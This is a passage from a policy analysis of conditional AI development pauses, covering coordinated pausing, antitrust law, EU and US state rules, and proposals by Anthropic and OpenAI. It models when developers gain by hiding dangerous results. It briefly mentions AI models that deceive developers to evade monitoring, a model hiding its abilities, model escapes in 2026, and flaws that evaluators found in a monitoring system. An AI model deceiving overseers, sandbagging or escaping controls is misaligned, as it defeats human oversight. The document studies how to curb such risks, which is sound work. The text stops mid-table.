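This assumes that the rival would keep to a shared pause until the end. The rival would gain by breaking the pause in the last period, because the careful company would have no time left to respond. If both companies foresee this, they may never start the pause. A shared pause is more stable if nobody knows when the race will end.

The careful company must also judge whether its rivals have joined the pause, so its decision to resume involves some of the ambiguity that Irving points to. A rival that starts no new training run may have joined, or may have finished its last run. A company eager to resume can choose the second interpretation. And because the company resumes if nobody follows, even when its safeguards are still inadequate, a limited pause serves more to encourage others to pause than to guarantee safety.

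The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a similar sequence for countries. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then trying hard to negotiate. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then move as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

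Anthropic acted alone in delaying its next pretraining run and moved engineers to safety work, as in Irving's plan. But it tied the end of the delay to its own progress. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei warned that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with security by January. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become, which falls far short of postponing a training run of their own.

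### Agreeing to pause together

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 GovAI paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that all developers should pause when one of them gets a dangerous test result. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. The other developers are notified and do the same with their own similar models. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and improves the safeguards. Work resumes only once certain safety thresholds are met.

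During the pause, developers would restrict access to similar models they had already released. To be able to do this, they would have to avoid publishing the weights of frontier models, since nobody can withdraw a model that others have downloaded. They would also hold back related research, in case it helped others build the same capability.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

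- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree with one another to pause under certain conditions.
- A single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them have agreed to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause.

"Coordinated Pausing", a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, calls the idea promising but sees serious practical and legal obstacles. Nobody has settled what counts as failing a test. The bar for failure should be high because a pause is so disruptive, but too high a bar would miss dangerous models. The paper also leaves open how similar two companies' models must be before a failure by one means the other has to pause. A narrow definition would let close competitors continue, while a broad one would halt companies that had found nothing dangerous. Alaga and Schuett expect some developers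 to skip the tests, which take time, and suggest protection for whistleblowers or an outside body with powers to investigate.

In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreement was so high partly because the question did not specify how dangerous the capabilities had to be.

Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, is the legal obstacle that most concerns Alaga and Schuett. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* raises the same problem for the plans of 2026. A safety motive is a weak defence in American courts. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that such bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous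 work, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. A narrow agreement on safety standards might fare better, but companies that misjudged the law could face criminal fines and lawsuits for three times the damage.

Companies have safer options. They may jointly ask the government to impose a limit, because the law protects lobbying. A company may also decide on its own to stop after a rival has stopped, since copying a competitor's public decision is not in itself an agreement. This is an advantage of Irving's plan over a pact. But a company that publicly offers to stay paused if its rivals join could be accused of inviting an agreement. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for using an earnings call to offer its only rival a truce in a price war.

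Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party, such as a shared auditor, could avoid some of the antitrust concerns because it would notify the other developers under a separate contract with each. But if every developer signed because it knew its rivals were signing the same terms, a court could still find that they had agreed among themselves.

In July 2026, AI company employees issued a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* puts the number of signatories in the thousands. The statement suggests that many people inside these companies, unlike Karnofsky, see the race as a coordination problem. But they do not decide what their employers do, and they asked for the means to slow down, which is easier to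 support than a halt.

Free Beacon doubts that an international agreement would hold. It points out that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that most American allies chose not to because the United States had promised to defend them. If that explanation is right, an agreement to slow AI would need powerful states willing to protect or reward the countries that complied.

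### Would a shared pause make companies more candid?

A company that finds a danger loses less by declaring it under a shared pause, because its rivals have to stop as well. In the earlier model, with a loss from declaring (D) of 100 and a penalty for deception (F) of 50, the company did better by hiding the danger if the chance of discovery was below 67 per cent. If a shared pause cuts D to 25, it does better by hiding only if that chance is below 33 per cent.

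That benefit depends on the others stopping. If the company thinks there is an even chance that they will, its expected D is 62.5, and hiding is the better choice as long as the chance of discovery is below 56 per cent. Under the purely voluntary version, a company has to declare before it knows whether the others will stop. Declaring also reveals to its competitors that the dangerous capability is within reach, which may help any that ignore the pause.

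A shared pause also gives every participant a stake in the others' test results. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of crossing a threshold in a given year, and that a developer loses 100 if it stops alone but 25 in a shared pause. A developer that stops only for its own results has an expected loss of 10. Under the shared scheme, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of the five triggers a pause, so each developer's expected loss is about the same. Each developer loses less per pause, but pauses are about four times as frequent, and most are triggered by another company's result.

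Without a shared pause, rivals would be among the most likely to expose a company that had hidden a capability. Under a shared pause, exposing it might force them to halt their own work, so the participants may prefer that nobody tests too closely. They could agree to use easy tests, or press a member not to report a doubtful result. A developer too far behind to have a similar model would still gain by speaking up, because the leaders would have to stop while it kept working.

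A shared auditor would reduce this pressure if it chose the tests and notified everyone of the results, since no company would have to report its own bad news. But if the developers it audits pay the auditor and can replace it, the auditor also has a reason to find nothing.

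## What do laws and regulators tie to a safety threshold?

Unlike a company's own pause policy, a law can penalize violations and let an official check the company's findings. So far, governments have used both powers sparingly. Of the European and American rules adopted by December 2026, only the European Union's explicitly empower an official to take a dangerous model off the market. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish their safety rules, follow them and report on them truthfully.

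All these laws include a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, but crossing it only makes a model subject to the law. The European threshold is 10²⁵ operations and the American one is 10²⁶. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each fragment of text the model learns from, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion fragments takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. A developer can hardly misjudge that number, but could much more easily misjudge whether the model is dangerous.

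| Rule | Danger threshold | What must happen when a model crosses it | Who declares it | Cost of a false or missing statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The developer must reduce the risk, and the Commission can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The developer, but the Commission can test the model itself | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
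| EU Code of Practice (for signatories) | Risk tiers that each signatory defines | The signatory must not go ahead until it finds the risk acceptable | The signatory | The Act's fines, if the failure also breaches the Act |
| California, SB 53 | Thresholds in the developer's own framework | Whatever the framework prescribes, plus disclosure | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE bill passed in 2025 | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer must not release the model | The developer, but the attorney general could sue | Up to $10 million, then $30 million |
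| New York, final RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | The developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California, with yearly audits from 2028 | The developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Thresholds that each company sets | "In the extreme", no development or deployment | The company | None |
| White House accord, 2026 | None in the announced milestones | Audits and internal controls, but no stop | The company and an auditor it hires | No legal penalty |

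The European rules can require a stop, and the New York bill of 2025 would have required one. The Seoul commitments also include a promise to stop, but nobody can enforce it. The three state laws require only disclosure, but if a developer's own framework promises a pause, the developer breaks the law by ignoring that promise.

### Europe

The AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market. According to Business Standard, developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, attack their own models to find weaknesses, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. They must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will.

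The stopping rule is in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to show developers how they could comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under the chapter, every signatory must examine four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers, usually by what the model can do, and allows a safety margin.

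A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the model's risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must act before going any further, which may mean keeping the model off the market, restricting it or recalling it. It must then assess the risks again.

Like Anthropic's 2025 policy, this wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a company can't go ahead just because it hasn't tested. But the signatory still writes the tiers and judges whether its model falls within them, so it can interpret them in its own favour. The code limits this discretion slightly. The signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be. It must also hire independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator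 can be found.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a risk. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company for refusing access or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

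If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the Commission, the Commission can also make them legally binding by formal decision. The developer could not then drop them on its own, as Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February. This is the closest any current law comes to giving an outside body control over a developer's safety commitments.

However, the Act's explicit stopping powers concern the market and do not include ordering a halt to a training run. A European duty to stop training therefore depends largely on a code that companies are free not to sign.

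### California, New York and Illinois

California nearly adopted a stopping rule in 2024. Its legislature passed Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of the new law.

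Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties under SB 53. Developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before offering a new model to others, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Their frameworks must explain how they set capability thresholds and what they do when a model reaches one, but the law doesn't prescribe either. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

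A company could therefore declare that its model poses a catastrophic risk and release it anyway without breaking SB 53, if its framework allowed this and its reports were accurate. The law itself gives a company little reason to hide a capability, because disclosing one does not lead to a stop.

Lawmakers also weakened the disclosure duties before the bill passed, through amendments listed in an analysis for the California Legislature. The amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. They also replaced public disclosure of assessments of models used only internally with confidential summaries to the state.

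A developer must report a model that deceives it to evade its controls or monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This could reveal a model that hides its abilities, as in Mohseni's game, but only if the developer catches it.

New York's legislature went further than California's when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill barred large developers from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed this ban. The final law takes effect in January 2027 and follows California's model, which requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents.

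The deleted ban depended on a model's actual risk, whereas a company's pause pledge depends on the risk the company declares. A developer that released a dangerous model would have broken the law even if it had assessed the model as safe, and the attorney general could have sued. But the word "unreasonable" would have let a company argue that it could not have known about the danger. As Polinsky and Shavell found for negligence, that defense can reward a company for learning less about its product. A court would also have needed evidence about the model's abilities, most of it held by the developer.

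In 2026, Illinois adopted the third state law. Like California's, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if anyone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

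The main novelty in Illinois is an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a compliance audit and notes that California and New York require nothing similar. A compliance auditor checks whether the company did what it promised in its framework. That could expose a skipped test or a published claim that contradicts the company's records. It is less likely to expose a generous reading of doubtful results, because the framework may leave that judgement to the company.

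Much of what the auditor finds may also stay private. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, explains that the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The attorney general receives the redacted report too. The developer must keep the full version while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

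All three states can fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a vague framework carries less legal risk for the developer than a precise one. A company can be fined if it promises to halt training when a model passes a certain score and then carries on, but it could hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate measures." Anthropic keeps a separate framework for California's law, so its more demanding scaling policy need not be the document the state enforces.

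### What a false statement costs

In the earlier model, the state fines matter little once a company faces a costly stop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that declaring a crossed threshold would cost a developer $500 million in delay and that its annual turnover is $50 billion. Hiding the crossing costs less on average than declaring it if the chance of discovery is below D / (D + F), where D is the cost of declaring and F is the penalty.

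| Maximum fine | F | Hiding pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|
| First violation in California, New York or Illinois | $1 million | 99.8% |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 99.4% |
| First violation under the 2025 New York bill | $10 million | 98% |
| European Union, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 25% |

F is larger than the fine because a state could charge several violations at once, and a company caught lying would also lose customers' trust and might face investor lawsuits. The European figure is a maximum that the Commission may never impose. Still, the state fines alone would not make a large developer tell the truth about a finding that threatened to halt its work. They may be enough when admitting the finding would only embarrass the developer, which is the usual case under these laws.

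In cases of mild concealment, good faith matters more than the size of the fine. California prosecutors would have to show that a statement was materially false or misleading and not an honest and reasonable mistake. A company that interpreted ambiguous biology results in its own favour would have a strong defence. The EU can fine a company for negligence as well as intent, but the Commission would still have to establish what a careful developer would have concluded.

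### Whistleblowers

Employees are most likely to notice a concealed result in a model that has never left the company, so laws that protect them raise the chance of discovery.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate, but the law doesn't protect them if they go to the press. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that they may report a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, which leaves out many of the outside testers who might see a bad result first. An engineer outside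 those safety roles would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

New York relies on its general whistleblower statute, which covers current and former employees and independent contractors. The Illinois law prohibits retaliation against people who disclose violations in good faith and requires employers to inform every employee of these rights, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the Illinois law's internal reporting rules among the features that distinguish it from the other two states' laws.

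The EU has the broadest protection on paper. Its Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, extends to contractors, trainees and former staff. It also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when danger is imminent or a regulator has failed to act. The AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. But member states apply the directive through their own laws, so it may give little protection to an employee in San Francisco.

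These protections help less against milder forms of concealment, because a researcher who thinks colleagues didn't try hard enough to elicit a model's abilities may not be sure that anyone broke the law.

### Promises made to governments

The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced, were the first attempt to get many developers to accept a conditional stop. Companies had until a summit in Paris the following February to publish their thresholds, but governments had no power to object to weak ones or punish companies that published none.

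The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker on this point. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors who assess safety, and that President Donald Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord.

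On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. It must set minimum internal standards within another month, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The controls respond to the year's escapes and are supposed to stop models from reaching computer systems in unexpected ways. However, an auditor who finds a dangerous model can't require the company to stop using it.

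Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, notes that a Trump executive order calls on developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. She doubts that officials could assess such systems that quickly without far more public-sector expertise.

### Amodei's proposed law

When Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay on 30 November 2026, he outlined five principles for federal legislation that would apply to companies at or near the frontier of AI. Two of them, embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a new model may help improve its successor, are ways to supervise and slow a developer that is still working. The other three would create a conditional stop.

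The first of these is a duty to assess risk. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents that their models cause. A government agency or an approved third party would then test and audit the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could follow a clear procedure to block its training, internal use or release.

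The fifth principle is the closest to a hard stop. Amodei considered two legal limits on the most powerful models: a cap on the computing power companies use to improve capabilities, or a prohibition on training or deploying a model at a given capability level without matching safeguards. UA.News reports that he prefers the prohibition and wants the responsible agency to set the levels. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* also describes the prohibition as a power for regulators to block training or deployment.

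This goes further than Anthropic's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for legal power to block or deter the deployment of a dangerous model. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It would have tied fines to a company's worldwide revenue and raised them for repeat offences, which is closer to the European approach than to the fixed sums set by American states.

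Amodei's law would hold every American frontier developer to a rule much like the one Anthropic removed from its own policy in February. This is consistent with Anthropic's stated reason for removing the rule, since a law would also bind its American rivals. The law is harder to reconcile with Amodei's view, in the same essay, that pausing AI development is undesirable. He appears to mean a halt to the whole field, whereas his fifth principle would stop only developers that lacked the required safeguards. But if the agency set levels that nobody could meet, the law would stop every American frontier developer.

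The proposal would also have an agency define the danger levels and outsiders do at least some of the testing, so a developer could no longer avoid a stop simply by interpreting its own results favourably. But the developer would still know far more about its model than the agency, and it would have as much to lose from a stop as before.

Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz quotes him, so that states can set stricter rules. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the legislation.

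### OpenAI's rising limit

A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They argued for limiting how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human intelligence, becomes relative to people. They thought even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if people could no longer understand it. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

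A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants the test at the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can see and understand what a model is doing. OpenAI says more capable models have become harder to monitor.

To locate the thresholds, OpenAI would use perplexity, along with other evaluations. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company calls this its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N fragments that actually appear in a passage, its perplexity is

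2^(−(log₂ p₁ + … + log₂ p_N) / N).

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments, so lower is better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged the main weakness, that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 160 bits, but one divides the passage into 100 fragments and the other into 80. The first has a perplexity of 2^1.6, or about 3, and the second 2², or 4. Dividing the bits by the number of characters instead of fragments would fix this, but the laboratories would also have to agree on which text to use.

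A measure like this helps honest reporting because nobody has to decide whether a model gives a novice "significant" help, and an inspector with the model and an agreed text could check the result quickly. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks, including breaking into computers, without improving its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay below a perplexity threshold without hiding anything while its models grew more dangerous.

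OpenAI promised to publish its own perplexity over time, although the numbers are commercially sensitive. It did not say who would set the levels or what would happen to a company that ignored them. It wants developers to share standards so that cautious ones do not lose out. It complains that it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable rules. Altman called the limit "a high-level idea" and wrote that the details would matter a lot.

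### Objections

The White House had already rejected a slowdown that autumn. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and contrasts his position with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China. He and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving. In early December, AP reported that he still resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

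David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has made this case in the most detail. In August he called an earlier proposal for a federal testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, quotes his prediction that models would wait in line for approval and China would win. He also accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep out competitors.

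The warning about delay is fair, since an understaffed agency could hold up safe models as well as dangerous ones. The charge of capture is weaker in one respect, because most start-ups would be exempt. The state laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, and Amodei's principles cover only companies near the frontier. But strict rules could still hurt a challenger that was about to catch up. UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who doubts that companies usually capture their regulators this way. He says capture tends to happen slowly and out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public.

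Other critics think Anthropic's lobbying contradicts its chief executive's essay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the five principles. But he points out that the company has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft that emerged in October. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Few results in the grey zone could meet that standard. According to Bullock, Anthropic says the bill was a mistake, and one of its lobbyists promised revisions. Bullock proposes that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

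Ramos had raised a similar suspicion that Amodei's September essay might be an attempt to prevent government regulation. She objected in particular to an oversight body that the companies might run themselves. The November principles partly address this objection by giving public authorities the power to block models.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose. If regulators tried, companies might continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". An agency with the power to stop a model would face the same doubtful evidence that Anthropic faced with Claude Opus 4. Unless the law put the burden of proof on the developer, the agency would often be unable to act.

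The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive regulation, and would permanently ban systems that surpass human intellectual abilities. No company could escape the pause by understating its model's capabilities, because the pause would not depend on test results. The permanent ban would still be open to that tactic, since someone would have to decide when a system had surpassed people.

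Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override only less strict state laws, and would add disclosure and audits for AI that helps to build its successors. As they describe it, the bill contains no power to stop a model, though a group of business leaders has urged Congress to create one. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto any such law. Overriding him would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 259 and 56, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

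## How could a stop be designed so that hiding a capability does not pay?

In the earlier model, a company that has crossed a threshold does better by hiding that when the chance of discovery, q, is below D / (D + F), where D is what the company loses by declaring and F is the penalty for deception. Lawmakers or companies could keep a stop and still make honesty the better choice by lowering D, raising q or F, or having someone other than the company make the declaration.

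### Making it cheaper to declare

A rule can replace one large stop with several smaller measures. Suppose a full stop would cost a company 100 and F is 50. The rule might divide that cost as follows.

| Measure | Cost of declaring | Hiding pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to the model and monitor all use | 10 | 17% |
| Stop using it for research on better models | 20 | 29% |
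| Hold back its release | 30 | 38% |
| Halt the training of stronger models | 40 | 44% |
| All four at once | 100 | 67% |

Companies already use measures like these. OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra instead of abandoning it. Reuters reports that Anthropic has delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

Smaller measures lower D only if a company can admit that a model has crossed one threshold without expecting to trigger the rest. If managers think the first admission will bring in inspectors who then find the other three, they will expect to lose nearly 100 by making it. They will expect a similar loss if a new model crosses several thresholds at once. A milder response also protects the public less if the model is dangerous.

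A company also expects to lose less from a pause if it knows what will end the pause. Suppose it loses 1 unit for each day of a pause. If it is sure it can resume after 30 days, its expected loss, D, is 30, and it gains by hiding a capability if the chance of being caught is below 38 per cent. If it thinks the pause is equally likely to last 30 or 100 days, D rises to 65, and it gains by hiding if that chance is below 57 per cent.

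Conditions for restarting should therefore describe work that staff can finish, such as installing named security controls or keeping out a team of hired attackers for two weeks. A requirement to prove that a model is harmless could never be met. The pauses of 2026 had less specific conditions for ending. For example, Anthropic will extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, which lets it respond to what it learns but gives outsiders no specific condition to check.

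None of this helps much if the necessary safeguards don't exist. Karnofsky thought that protection against state-backed hackers might take years. If so, a 30-day pause would end before the protection was ready, however the rule was worded. The regulator would then have to let the company resume without it or keep extending the pause, and a company that expects extensions will include them in D from the start.

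### Leniency for early self-reports

Kaplow and Shavell's remedy was to charge people less for confessing than they could expect to pay by staying silent. This has been tested on companies in antitrust law, where the US Justice Department gives immunity from criminal prosecution to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses. About one company a year applied until 1993, when the department made immunity automatic for companies that came forward before an investigation began. Within a few years, more than one a month applied. The economist Nathan Miller later found that the number of cartels the department uncovered rose soon after the change and then fell below its old level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones.

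Cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will confess first. An AI developer that hides a test result has no accomplice who might confess, but its employees could report it. If the developer loses the discount for self-reporting once someone else reports the problem, its managers must consider whether a tester will report it before they do.

The discount is harder to design than in antitrust, where a prosecutor can waive a fine, because a regulator that waives the stop leaves a dangerous model in use. The regulator could instead let a candid company keep selling its older models, or move it to the front of the queue for government testing so that its pause ends sooner. The regulator would also need to set a short deadline for reporting, since a company could otherwise hide a result for months and confess just before someone found it. An assessor who can read the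 test logs could establish when the company first knew about the result.

### Waiting periods and computing power

Some triggers don't require anyone to decide whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic adopted one on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. According to UA.News, staff may still use it for safety, security and compliance work. Amodei has proposed a federal law requiring a longer wait, initially about 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more powerful model may help improve its successors. The wait would have narrow exceptions for safety work, and the responsible agency could extend it considerably.

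Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wants to keep AI systems from improving one another faster than people can follow, but the wait would also give companies less reason to hide bad test results. A company has to wait whatever its tests show, so a bad result delays it only by any time added after the wait ends.

Suppose a bad finding would keep a company from using a new model for research until it had done 90 days of work on safeguards. Each day costs 1, and F is 50. The company tests the model and works on safeguards during the wait.

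| Length of the fixed wait | Extra cost of a bad finding | Hiding pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 64% |
| 14 days | 76 | 60% |
| 60 days | 30 | 38% |
| 90 days | 0 | Never |

A wait of 60 to 90 days changes the incentive to hide a capability far more than a 14-day wait, which barely changes it. This calculation covers only the use of a new model in research. Neither wait restricts releases, so a finding that also delayed the model's release would still cost the company sales.

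Anthropic's wait is also too short to slow research much. According to Reuters, METR found earlier in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If AI help doubles the pace, 14 days without any would delay research by about seven days. The actual delay must be shorter, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model, and Business Standard describes AI assistance as only one factor in the faster progress.

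A waiting period still requires some judgement, because someone has to decide which models are "significantly more powerful". A company could release an improvement in ten small updates, none of which looks significant. It could also describe research on better models as safety work, since the two often overlap.

Computing power is a more objective trigger. A large training run uses thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and it leaves records with cloud providers and accountants who have no part in safety testing. A company would find it hard to understate such a run by half, but it might understate a biology result without anyone noticing. OpenAI's perplexity measure has a similar advantage, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the company's release of such data for its past models "an excellent sign".

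### What simple triggers get wrong

Computing power is a poor guide to danger. A small model trained on pathogens could be more harmful than a huge one trained to translate novels. The computing power needed to produce a given ability also falls over time. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, training methods become three times as efficient. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to produce today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. To keep catching that ability, a regulator would have to cut its threshold by two-thirds every year, and would soon be stopping companies with much smaller budgets.

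Whether this inaccuracy is acceptable depends on how badly companies would slant a more accurate test. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, that each dangerous model the rule misses does society 100 units of harm, and that each needless stop does 5.

| Trigger | Dangerous models stopped (of 10) | Harmless models stopped (of 90) | Cost of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
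| Capability test, honestly run | 9 | 9 | 145 |
| Computing threshold | 8 | 32 | 360 |
| Capability test, slanted by the company | 4 | 2 | 610 |

Although the computing threshold stops 32 harmless models, it does less damage than the slanted test, but much more than the honest one. A law could combine the threshold with capability tests, using computing power to determine which models must wait and be tested, and the test results to determine which must stop.

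### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders can raise the chance of discovery by testing models themselves or by working inside the company. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, the teams would have offices, access badges and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the plan a "great idea" and said his company would do the same.

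OpenAI had already tried a small version. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks in July and August. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, whose devices never left the building. The researchers still found several weaknesses in the monitoring system that OpenAI had missed. But they gave the full 61-page report only to OpenAI and had agreed to publish just a broad summary.

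Anthropic went further in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

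OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four outside groups. Its arrangements are narrower than Anthropic's with METR.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders can examine | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
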